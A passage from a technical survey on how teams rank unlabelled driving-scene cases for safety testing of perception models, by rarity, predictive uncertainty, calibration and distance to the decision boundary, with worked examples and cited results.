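They then tested whether these objects improved the detector. People had already labelled 10% of the driving data. The team chose 3% of the remaining objects for people to label and left the rest to an automatic labeller. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without false alarms, rose to 0.571 on large vehicles, 31% higher than a baseline without this selection. A detector trained entirely on human labels reached 0.602, and having people label 6% of the remaining objects was enough to match it.

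Selecting the objects on which the detector was wrong or unconfident worked slightly worse than random selection, scoring 0.341 against 0.355 on large vehicles in a simpler setup without the automatic labeller. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such errors mostly involve difficult objects, from which the detector learns little.

It is reasonable to leave difficult objects out of training data if more examples of them would not help the detector, but they should stay in a safety test. A child mostly hidden behind a parked car is still in danger. Density is relevant to testing because when Jiang and colleagues grouped vehicles by it, the share that the detectors found fell strongly as the vehicles became rarer. The rarest included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also several boxes that people had labelled wrongly, so someone should check the rarest cases before building tests from them.

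### Rarity of keywords

Later work replaced feature vectors with words. Ye, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *VLMine*, a study from the robotaxi company Cruise, ask a vision-language model to describe the unusual road users in an image, and a language model to reduce the description to keywords. For driving scenes, the novelty score depends on the frequency of the rarest keyword:

novelty = −min(k₁, …, kₙ)

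where kᵢ is how often keyword i occurs in the collected data. Taking the minimum keeps a street full of ordinary cars from hiding one construction truck. Ye and colleagues don't ask the model directly whether an image is rare, because its answer would reflect its own general knowledge and not the contents of their dataset.

This method might catch the printed woman if the model writes something like "van with a picture of a woman". But in one image the model detected a badly parked van and missed a fire engine, and in another it mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck.

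Using the same Waymo data and a similar 3% budget, Ye and colleagues report an average precision of 38.0 for keywords on vehicles of eight metres or more, against 27.1 for a method they call D-REM and attribute to Jiang and colleagues. They describe D-REM as measuring disagreement among several models, but in the 2022 study that is the name of the density method. The comparison therefore seems to show that keywords work better than disagreement, but not whether they work better than density. For pedestrians under 1.2 metres, keywords had no clear advantage, scoring 9.6 against 10.4.

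*Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) combines vision-language models with outlier detection to choose scenes with rare objects for labelling.

### Rare in the data, rare on the road

Rarity affects total risk in two opposite ways. A case with few training examples is more likely to cause a failure. But if the training data are representative of real driving, few examples also mean few encounters, which lowers total risk. A team that includes rarity in a significance score has to decide whether it should raise or lower the score.

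Which effect wins depends on how fast the model improves with more examples. Suppose a common case has 10,000 training examples and a rare one has 100, and that failures are equally severe. The car then meets the common case 100 times for every encounter with the rare one:

| | Common case | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, if 100 times the data cuts failures tenfold | 0.01 | 0.1 |
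| Total risk | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Failure probability, if 100 times the data cuts failures a hundredfold | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Total risk | 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

Suppose one case is 100 times as common as another, both in training and in use, and failures in the two cases are equally harmful. If the failure probability falls with the square root of the number of training examples, the model is ten times as likely to fail on an instance of the rare case, but the common case carries ten times the total risk. The total risks are equal if the failure probability is inversely proportional to the number of examples, and the rare case carries more risk only if the probability falls faster than that. In general, if the failure probability is proportional to n⁻ᵃ for n examples, total risk is proportional to n¹⁻ᵃ.

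Rare events with severe outcomes can affect safety as much as frequent events, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a study from the supplier Bosch.

The calculation also assumes that training data mirror the road, which fails for cases like the newly arrived rental scooters. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets lack electric scooters, and that a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Bad weather is a similar gap for a model trained only on Cityscapes. Sorting cases by both rarity and exposure brings out such gaps:

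| | Well covered by the training data | Thinly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Common on the road | Cars in daylight | Rental scooters soon after their arrival; rain, for a model trained on Cityscapes |
| Rare on the road | Wheelchair users, after the team has added many images of them | Geese on a motorway |

Rarity in the training data is not enough to distinguish the scooters from the geese. The top right cell deserves attention first, because the model is likely to fail on the cases there and will encounter them often.

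### Where rarity misleads

A case can be rare in the training data without being hard for the model. Schmidt and colleagues added fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, and measured how well their two networks, U3HS and P2F, picked out the obstacles. As the fog thickened, the AUROC of the density score rose from 60.5 to 88.2, so the images became easier to tell apart from the training data. Between clear weather and the densest fog, U3HS's average precision at finding obstacles fell from 55.8 to 50.1, while P2F's rose slightly, from 66.6 to 69.6.

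A mistake on a rare input may be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that mistakes a new kind of sign for another, but both signs require the car to stop. Conversely, many hard cases are common. Distant and partly hidden vehicles appear on almost every drive, so a rarity score ranks them low.

Density also depends on how a team describes its data. Suppose pedestrians are equally common at every distance between 5 and 105 metres, so that the density is 0.01 per metre everywhere. If the team instead describes each pedestrian by apparent height in the image, which is proportional to 1 divided by the distance, nearby pedestrians are spread over a wider range of values than distant ones. The density per unit of height is then 25 times lower for a pedestrian at 10 metres than for one at 50 metres, although the pedestrians are the same.

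Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far this can go. If f is a reversible change of description, the new density in one dimension is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is how much f stretches the scale around x. By choosing f, one can make every case equally dense, or reverse the ranking. Their result holds even if the density model is perfect, so collecting more data would not solve the problem.

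Density scores may still be useful. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier flow models trained on raw pixels gave unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Their own flow did well because it used features that a detector had learned. But a team that picks a feature space is deciding which differences between cases matter, much as it does when it sets relevance weights. It can at least check that choice by ranking the cases with two or three feature extractors and examining those whose rank changes most.

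None of these methods can rank a case that nobody has thought of or recorded. The formula from Mao and colleagues gives every element with a count of zero the same score, whether it is a harmless balloon or a cable hanging across the road at windscreen height. A density model can tell images of these objects apart, but only once a camera or simulator has produced them. Abrecht and colleagues expect some gap between the data and the operational design domain to remain however much a team collects, so they also want vehicles monitored for unfamiliar inputs after deployment.

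## How uncertain the model is

A team can compute a model's predictive uncertainty without knowing the right answer, so this measure suits unlabelled cases. The team has to run the model on each case, but that costs little compared with paying people to label images. The measure's weakness is that it relies on the same model whose mistakes the team is trying to find.

### Scores from the predicted probabilities

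Three common scores use only the probabilities p₁, …, p_K that a classifier gives to its K classes:

- one minus the top probability: 1 − max pₖ
- entropy: −Σ pₖ ln pₖ
- the Gini score: 1 − Σ pₖ²

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposed using Gini impurity to decide which test images people should label first. Gini impurity is the chance that two classes drawn at random from the predicted probabilities are different.

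| Predicted probabilities | One minus top probability | Entropy | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.93 and 0.07 (the printed woman) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Entropy is the expected −ln p loss under the model's own probabilities, so the printed woman's entropy of 0.25 is the loss we would expect for her if the detector's probabilities were correct. One minus the top probability is the expected loss when a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the Gini score is the expected sum of squared errors. All three are therefore expected losses without the relevance weight, and they are wrong whenever the model's probabilities are wrong.

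The three scores always give the same ranking when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose a detector gives one shape probabilities of 0.5 for a pedestrian, 0.5 for a cyclist and 0 for a post, and gives another shape 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. One minus the top probability is higher for the first shape (0.50 against 0.45), but the Gini score (0.60 against 0.50) and the entropy are higher for the second.

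The choice between top probability and entropy as the uncertainty score may matter little in practice. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested how well such scores separate right from wrong predictions on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and both had an AUROC of 92.3.

### Several predictions for one input

A probability of 0.5 may mean that the image is ambiguous, or that the detector was trained on too few similar images to learn the answer. Several methods are meant to tell these apart.

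Monte Carlo dropout makes a trained network slightly random. Dropout disables a random share of the neurons at each training step, and engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image 10 or 100 times, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers indicates how uncertain the model is.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starts. Waymo's researchers used an ensemble of five detectors to find rare vehicles. An ensemble takes more computation than dropout because the team has to train every member.

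Dirichlet-based methods need only one run of the network. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class, which engineers interpret as evidence for that class. The probability of a class is its share of the total evidence. With two classes, evidence of 50 and 50 gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and so does evidence of 1 and 1. A common uncertainty score, the number of classes divided by the total evidence, is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second. Because the network outputs the evidence, it can be too high for an unfamiliar object.

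No method of estimating a model's uncertainty is reliably the best. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout with ensembles on small regression tasks. On an energy efficiency dataset, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training examples, and the ensemble almost certainly better with 200.

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) ran a larger comparison on driving scenes. They tested dropout, small changes to the input such as flipping the image, predictions from earlier video frames, and combinations of these. They found no repeatable improvement over a single ordinary run for any combination of dataset and network. For finding badly segmented images in the harder task, where the network must also separate individual objects, the single run was usually the best choice. A team might therefore start with scores from a single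 run and check on its own data whether methods that need more computation find more errors.

### What disagreement reveals

With several predictions for each input, a team can split the uncertainty into two parts. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* and a related paper, both from 2026, describe the usual method. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measures total uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) measures the aleatoric part by averaging the entropies of the separate predictions. The difference between the two is the disagreement between the models, which serves as an estimate of the epistemic part:

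entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

Here is how that works for an ensemble of two detectors:

| Case | Probability of "person" from each detector | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dim shape at dusk | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A person in an unusual costume | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| The printed woman | 0.93 and 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

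The first two cases have the same total uncertainty but need different remedies. The detectors agree that the dim shape could be either, so more images like it would not help much, though a lidar reading might. They disagree about the costume because their training data did not determine the answer, so more examples should help. A team choosing training data should therefore rank cases by disagreement. For a safety test, it should use total uncertainty, since the car can hit a person in either case.

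The split is only an estimate, and it can be wrong for the printed woman. If the training set contains no printed vans, all members of the ensemble may learn the same wrong rule. Their disagreement score is then zero, even though the loss on this example is almost entirely epistemic by the definition in *DEUP*, because more data would fix the mistake.

### From uncertainty to types of corner case

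A car's detector has to locate objects as well as classify them, so its predictions of an object's position, class and pixels can each be uncertain. In *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024) tried to use all three uncertainties to find corner cases without labels. Their research group also proposed the relevance-weighted loss.

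Researchers added dropout to Mask R-CNN, a network that outputs a class, a box and a mask (the object's outline in pixels) for each object. They ran every image 10 or 100 times and grouped the outputs that seemed to belong to the same object. For each group, they calculated how much the class probabilities, the edges of the box and the area of the mask varied, and how well the box and mask matched.

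They then used labelled images to sort the detections into five categories. Overlap here means intersection over union. These are the counts with 10 runs, for NuImages, a set of images from car cameras, and COCO, a set of everyday photographs:

| Category | Class | Overlap | NuImages | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Right | Above 0.5 | 100,309 (55.6%) | 23,778 (35.2%) |
| Localisation corner case | Right | 0.1 to 0.5 | 9,800 (5.4%) | 3,213 (4.8%) |
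| Classification corner case | Wrong | Above 0.5 | 4,373 (2.4%) | 1,714 (2.5%) |
| Corner case of both kinds | Wrong | 0.1 to 0.5 | 3,050 (1.7%) | 1,189 (1.8%) |
| False positive | Any | Below 0.1 or no match | 63,025 (34.9%) | 37,675 (55.8%) |

The detector also missed 18,542 of the 136,074 labelled objects in NuImages, or about 14%. Missed objects may be the most dangerous failures for a pedestrian detector, but uncertainty can't be used to find them, because the network predicts no class, box or mask whose variation could be measured.

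Heidecker and colleagues then tried to predict the category from the uncertainty alone. The best of five standard classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.50 with 10 runs, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. It did not separate localisation errors from false positives well. The score fell to 0.45 with 100 runs, but was 0.58 with the original network without dropout. The researchers suspect that the repeated runs lower the score by producing many detections of objects that don't exist. The scores need some caution because the paper prints almost identical values for NuImages and COCO, although the two datasets are very different.

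The individual measures were weak too. With dropout, the best was the overlap between repeated masks. Its rank correlation with the true overlap was 0.56 on NuImages with 100 runs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the other measures had much lower correlations.

Finally, Heidecker and colleagues used the method to choose training data. They divided the NuImages training set into four parts, trained the network on the first, and ran it on the second. They added every image with at least one predicted corner case to the training data, retrained the network, and moved on to the next part. After four cycles they had left out about 6,000 images, or 10%, and the network did better than one trained on the full set. They left out so few because almost every image contained a predicted corner case.

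This result is promising but preliminary. Heidecker and colleagues had not yet checked whether it was statistically consistent. They also compared the selection only with training on all the data, so it is unclear whether a random 90% would have done as well in the same four cycles.

They acknowledge that they still needed a measure of how relevant each corner case is to vehicle safety or to training. Their method puts a badly outlined lorry behind a fence in the same category as a badly outlined child in the lane. Breitenstein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, had already proposed an overlap score that gives more weight to relevant pixels. But that score compares a prediction with the correct labels, so it can't rank unlabelled cases.

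The group does not seem to have published a follow-up that directly fills this gap. Others have worked on making the uncertainty more trustworthy. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026) replace the single mask with a set of possible masks, and guarantee a chosen probability that at least one of them overlaps well with the true object. The size of the set varies with the difficulty of the object, so it could serve as an uncertainty score. They tested the method on vehicles, among other things. Such guarantees assume that new images resemble the ones used to set up the method, which is doubtful for corner cases.

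### Calibration

When a well-calibrated model makes predictions with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% of them are correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a detector makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 57 right, so its accuracy matches its confidence. It makes another 40 with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6, which is 0.2 below its confidence. Those 40 are 0.4 of all the predictions, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

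Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score zₖ for each class, and temperature scaling divides all these scores by one number T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all the classes j

Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest −ln p loss on labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its top class. With T = 2, for example, the probability that the model assigns to "person" for the printed woman falls from 0.93 to 0.78.

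If a team ranks two-class predictions by uncertainty alone, temperature scaling doesn't change the order at all, because it moves every probability towards 0.5 without letting one overtake another. It matters once the team multiplies uncertainty by a relevance weight. Take the printed woman with a weight of 4 and a distant shape with a top probability of 0.6 and a weight of 1:

| | Printed woman | Distant shape | Which ranks first |
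|---|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 4 × 0.07 = 0.28 | 1 × 0.40 = 0.40 | Distant shape |
| After scaling with T = 2 | 4 × 0.22 = 0.86 | 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 | Printed woman |

(The last row uses unrounded probabilities.) A weighted score built from uncalibrated probabilities may therefore give the wrong order even if its weights are right.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking, though. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration describes only the average. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but a team can't use its scores to choose which images to test.

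### Calibration on unfamiliar data

Temperature scaling fits T to a validation set of labelled images, few of which are corner cases. If the detector needs T = 1.5 in clear weather and T = 4 in dense fog, but the validation set contains hardly any fog, the fitted value will be close to 1.5. The detector will then be far too confident in fog.

Lehmann and colleagues measured this effect on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 networks, trained a simple classifier on the features of each, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud, and almost every model became overconfident. For the networks that had learned from satellite or aerial images, the calibration error under moderate cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

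The model with the best calibration on clean images was often not the best on cloudy ones. The rank correlation between the models' calibration on clean images and under moderate cloud was only 0.07. Teams that compare models' uncertainty scores should therefore do so on difficult data.

The results from driving scenes are similar. When Smith and Ferrie trained networks on real streets and tested them on simulated ones, or the reverse, both calibration and the detection of bad segmentations became much worse in absolute terms.

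Ensembles help only partly. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compared a full ensemble with a single network, dropout and an ensemble that uses fewer resources on CIFAR-10. The full ensemble did best, but on the most heavily corrupted images it was right only 57.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.206. For one of the networks that Lehmann and colleagues tested, an ensemble reduced the calibration error under moderate cloud but increased it under the heaviest cloud.

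The most encouraging evidence comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as a different hospital scanner or a different region. These were their main findings:

- For a single model, it helped to add unrelated images to the data used for calibration. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images.
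- Ensembles were better calibrated than single models, especially when the team calibrated each member before averaging. Adding the texture images to the calibration of an ensemble often made it worse.
- Models that started from large networks with broad earlier training were better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

The last finding seems to conflict with the satellite results, where networks with extensive earlier training were badly overconfident. One possible reason is that Roschewitz and colleagues continued to train the large networks on each task, while Lehmann and colleagues froze theirs and trained only a simple classifier on top. The studies also tested different kinds of change, and heavy simulated cloud may hide so much of an image that no method could classify it.

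Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods that improved calibration on unfamiliar data often made it worse on familiar data, sometimes noticeably. Some newer methods act during training instead. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of image corruption, and good results when a language model, Llama3-8B, answered questions from datasets it had not trained on.

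### Confident mistakes

The most serious objection to ranking cases by uncertainty is that the model may be confident and wrong. Such cases rank near the bottom, although they may be the most dangerous because nothing in the output would make the car slow down. The printed woman is one such case. Temperature scaling can lower the model's confidence about her, but it lowers confidence in the other cases too, so she stays near the bottom.

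Confident mistakes are common enough to matter. Lehmann and colleagues tried to avoid errors by setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain disappeared as the corruption worsened, and for the most overconfident models, setting predictions aside eventually lowered accuracy. *RAT* (2025) found that every confidence score it tested was worse at detecting errors among high-confidence predictions. The score that declined least was based on how far an input can change before the prediction changes.

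One way to judge how uncertain a model is about a case is to check the case's neighbourhood, meaning the training examples with the most similar features. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two warning signs. A case is ambiguous if its neighbourhood supports another class almost as strongly as the predicted one. It is atypical if even the predicted class has few examples nearby.

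Suppose the density of "person" examples around a case is 0.02 and the density of "vehicle" examples is 0.01. If the classes are equally common, the probability of "person" is only 0.67, so the case is ambiguous. Another case has densities of 0.0002 and 0.000001. Its probability of "person" is 0.995, but the density of "person" examples is a hundred times lower than in the first case, so it is atypical, which a score based on probabilities alone would miss.

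Li and colleagues combined the two signs and compared the result with 23 other methods in 18 tests on clean, corrupted and adversarial data. Their method was best at putting errors near the front of the list in 14 tests and second best in the other four.

In Gogulapati's tests, by contrast, adding a distance in feature space to the top probability and entropy lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 92.4 to 88.1. But Gogulapati used one network and only clean images, on which the probabilities already worked well. The distance was also crude, since it was measured to the centre of the predicted class rather than to the nearest examples. Roschewitz and colleagues used distances to nearest neighbours to adjust the temperature for each image, which helped on some datasets, hurt on others and made little difference on many. Neighbourhood checks therefore seem worth trying, but any particular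 version may not help.

Like density scores, they can repeat the mistakes of the model whose features they use. The printed woman looks neither ambiguous nor atypical if the model's features place her among real pedestrians. The satellite study offers some evidence of this problem. When Lehmann and colleagues corrupted the input, networks trained on satellite or aerial images changed their features less than networks trained on everyday photographs. They were also more often confidently wrong on images whose features had changed (14% of predictions, against 6%). Lehmann and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

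High uncertainty is therefore a good reason to test a case, but confident predictions need checking too. To estimate how many errors it would miss by skipping them, a team can label a random sample. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can be 95% sure that the error rate among such predictions is below about 1%. That figure holds only for cases like the ones sampled, so a sample of clear-weather images can't be used to estimate the error rate in fog. Even 1% may be too high if the errors are missed pedestrians in the car's path.

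## How close a case lies to the decision boundary

The distance to the decision boundary depends on what happens when the input changes, whereas predictive uncertainty comes from the model's output on one fixed input. If a detector misses a pedestrian when her coat is made slightly darker, the case seems worth testing even though the detector gets the original image right. Like uncertainty, distance needs no labels. There is also some reason to hope it catches confident mistakes, since a score of this kind held up best among the high-confidence predictions in *RAT*.

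### The distance for a linear classifier

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the distance at an input x as the length of the smallest change r that alters the predicted class:

distance(x) = min ‖r‖ such that class(x + r) ≠ class(x)

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so the boundary is where the score is zero. Adding r to the input changes the score by w·r, which means that r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). The size of w·r is at most ‖w‖ × ‖r‖, and it is that large only when r points along w. The shortest route therefore runs along w, at right angles to the boundary, and its length is

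distance(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (2, 1) has a score of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the input's distance from the boundary is 5/5 = 1. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the input to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.

Dividing the score by ‖w‖ keeps the distance the same when w and b are scaled together. If both double, the score rises from 5 to 10, but the boundary doesn't move and the distance is still 1. A common formula for turning the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), gives 0.993 before the doubling and 0.99995 after it. A model can therefore become more confident about an input that is no further from the boundary.

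With more than two classes, the same formula gives the distance to the boundary with each rival class, using the difference between the two classes' scores and the difference between their lists of weights. Suppose the score for "person" is 4 above "cyclist" and 6 above "post", and the weight differences have lengths 2 and 6. The distances are then 4/2 = 2 and 6/6 = 1, so the boundary with "post" is nearest, even though "cyclist" has the second-highest score.

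### Upper and lower bounds for deep networks

The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, so no simple formula gives an input's distance from it. DeepFool, the algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current input, moves the input to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats this until the predicted class changes.

If the input is a single number x and the score is x² − 2, the boundary is at √2, or about 1.414. DeepFool starts from 3, where the score is 7 and the slope is 6, so its first step moves down by 7/6 to 1.833. The next two steps reach 1.462 and 1.415. DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

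An image can change in many directions, so DeepFool may reach a boundary point that isn't the nearest one, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't guarantee that it finds the minimum. Like any successful adversarial attack, DeepFool gives an upper bound on the distance, and some attacks give very loose bounds. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, while those of a faster one-step attack averaged 4.7%. A team that relied on the faster attack would think the boundary was about 25 times as far away as DeepFool's result suggests.

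A robustness certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction, which gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the simplest way to compute one. The verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel can take under changes up to a given size, then calculates the range of values that each layer can output. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change up to that size can alter the prediction.

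This method is often too cautious. Suppose two neurons both output x, and the final score is 1 plus the first neuron minus the second. The score is always 1. But if x lies between 2 and 4, a verifier that treats the neurons separately gets a range from −1 to 3, so it cannot rule out a negative score.

Exact verification avoids the problem but requires a lot of computation. It is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every network. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the computation required in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

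A team will therefore usually have a range for each case instead of a single distance. If one case lies between 0.01 and 0.03 from the boundary and another between 0.02 and 0.05, the team can't tell which is closer.

### The gap between the top two scores

The gap between the two highest class scores can stand in for the distance to the decision boundary. It takes much less computation, since it needs only a single run of the network. For linear classifiers, the gap is proportional to the distance if the differences between the classes' weight vectors all have the same length. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how well the gap works for deep networks.

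One study tested 32 networks that had been trained to resist adversarial changes. For each network, it used an attack to estimate how far 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 were from the decision boundary. It then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by the gap between the network's two highest scores. For 30 of the networks, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 84% to 93% of pairs of images. The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. These rose to 0.57 and 0.62 when the gap was replaced by the output of a small extra network, trained to predict the distance using the original network's features.

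Ngnawé and colleagues set a threshold on the gap that flagged 95% of the images whose classification an attacker could change by altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. For the two exceptional networks, the threshold also flagged about 83% of the images that were not vulnerable, compared with 12% to 33% for the other networks. A team should therefore check the correlation on its own network before relying on the gap.

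Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that distances may mean little for networks without such training, because an attacker can change the predicted class of almost every image with a tiny alteration.

The gap between the two highest scores overlaps with measures of uncertainty. When a network turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, the gap equals ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. For the woman printed on the van, it is ln(0.93/0.07), or about 2.6. With two classes, ranking cases by the gap gives the same order as ranking them by the top probability.

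### Distance-based surprise adequacy

Another stand-in uses the training examples on either side of the boundary. Kim and colleagues proposed distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) alongside their density score, and it works in three steps:

1. Find the training example of the predicted class whose neuron activations are nearest to those of the new input, and call the distance between them a.
2. From that training example, find the nearest one of any other class, and call this distance b.
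3. Divide a by b.

A high ratio means the input is far from its own class relative to the distance between the classes. Computing the ratio for a whole test set is slow because the number of distances grows quadratically, but Weiss and colleagues released a version that takes up to 97% less time.

Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, noticed that b does not depend directly on where the new input lies. Suppose activations are points on a line, with one "person" example at 2 and one "vehicle" example at 10, and the network predicts "person" for three new inputs. Their first modification measures b from the new input itself:

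| Position of the new input | Original DSA | First modification |
|---|---|---|
| 3, close to the "person" example | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 6, halfway between the classes | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| −2, on the far side of "person" | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

Unlike the original ratio, the modified ratio distinguishes the input halfway between the classes from the one on the far side. It reaches 1 when an input is equally close to both classes.

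Both versions fail if the training set contains a near-copy of an odd input, because *a* is then close to zero and the input looks ordinary. To avoid this, the second modification measures distances to the centre of each class, and the third measures them to the centre of a small group of neighbours, such as the 20 nearest.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well each version separated wrong from right predictions on the MNIST digits and on photographs of metal castings, which a network had to sort into defective and normal. These are the AUROCs, with activations from the first and last layers they tried:

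| Version | Digits, first layer | Digits, last layer | Castings, first layer | Castings, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 | 97.6 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| Distances from the input itself | 96.6 | 98.3 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Class centres | 91.1 | 98.8 | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| Centres of nearby examples | 98.1 | 99.7 | 94.4 | 99.1 |

The last version also did best on digits altered by four kinds of adversarial attack. For one of these attacks, its AUROC was 96.7, compared with 83.9 for the original.

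The casting results rest on only about 15 errors, because the network was right on 97.9% of 715 test images. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the four versions only with each other, so their results don't show that any of them finds more errors than the network's own top probability.

### Following the boundary as it moves

A network's decision boundary shifts during training, so inputs near it may change class. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use these shifts to rank inputs. If their method applied to segmentation, it would probably have picked out the heart patient whose segmentation scores fluctuated between saved versions of the network.

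Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in a classifier's training. The features of each class bunch tightly around their average, the averages spread out evenly, and the network comes close to choosing the class with the nearest average. Liu and colleagues measure how evenly the classes are spread in each checkpoint (a saved version of the network) by comparing the angles between the classes' weights. Starting with the final checkpoint, they select 30 from the last 90% of training that differ as much as possible on this measure.

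For each input, they then compare the probabilities from every selected checkpoint m with those from the final one, T:

instability = average over m of ½ Σ |pₖ(m) − pₖ(T)|, summed over the classes k

If the final checkpoint gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an earlier one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the difference between them is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The final score is the sum of this instability and one minus the gap between the final checkpoint's top two probabilities, with both terms first put on a common scale.

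The study used seven datasets of images and text, with two networks for each. Its main measure plots the number of failures found against the number of inputs tested, and divides the area under that curve by the area for a perfect ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random orders scored 0.51 to 0.65. These are the averages over the two networks:

| Dataset | Top probability | Original DSA | Checkpoint method |
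|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.898 | 0.889 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.907 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.829 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.846 | 0.834 | 0.889 |

The checkpoint method beat all 12 alternatives, including random order, on 13 of the 14 pairs of dataset and network. On the first 500 inputs, which matter most to a team with a small budget, it did best on nine pairs. DSA beat the top probability on only six pairs, and never by more than 0.005.

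Most of the improvement came from the choice of checkpoints. Averaged over all 14 pairs, instability without that choice or the gap scored 0.885, barely above the 0.883 for the top probability. Adding the gap raised the score to 0.888, adding the choice of checkpoints raised it to 0.903, and adding both raised it to 0.909. So the boundary's movement seems to contain information that a single run lacks, while closeness to the final boundary adds little more.

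The method needs the saved checkpoints, which a company that buys a finished model may not have. It is also slower than simple uncertainty scores, taking 374 seconds instead of 19 to rank the Tiny ImageNet test set with the larger network.

### Far from the boundary and wrong

Distance measures how hard a prediction is to change, but not whether it is right. If the printed woman lies far on the wrong side of the boundary, a ranking by closeness puts her near the bottom, just as a ranking by uncertainty does. Ngnawé and colleagues make the same point about their own score, since a vulnerable input may be on either side of the boundary.

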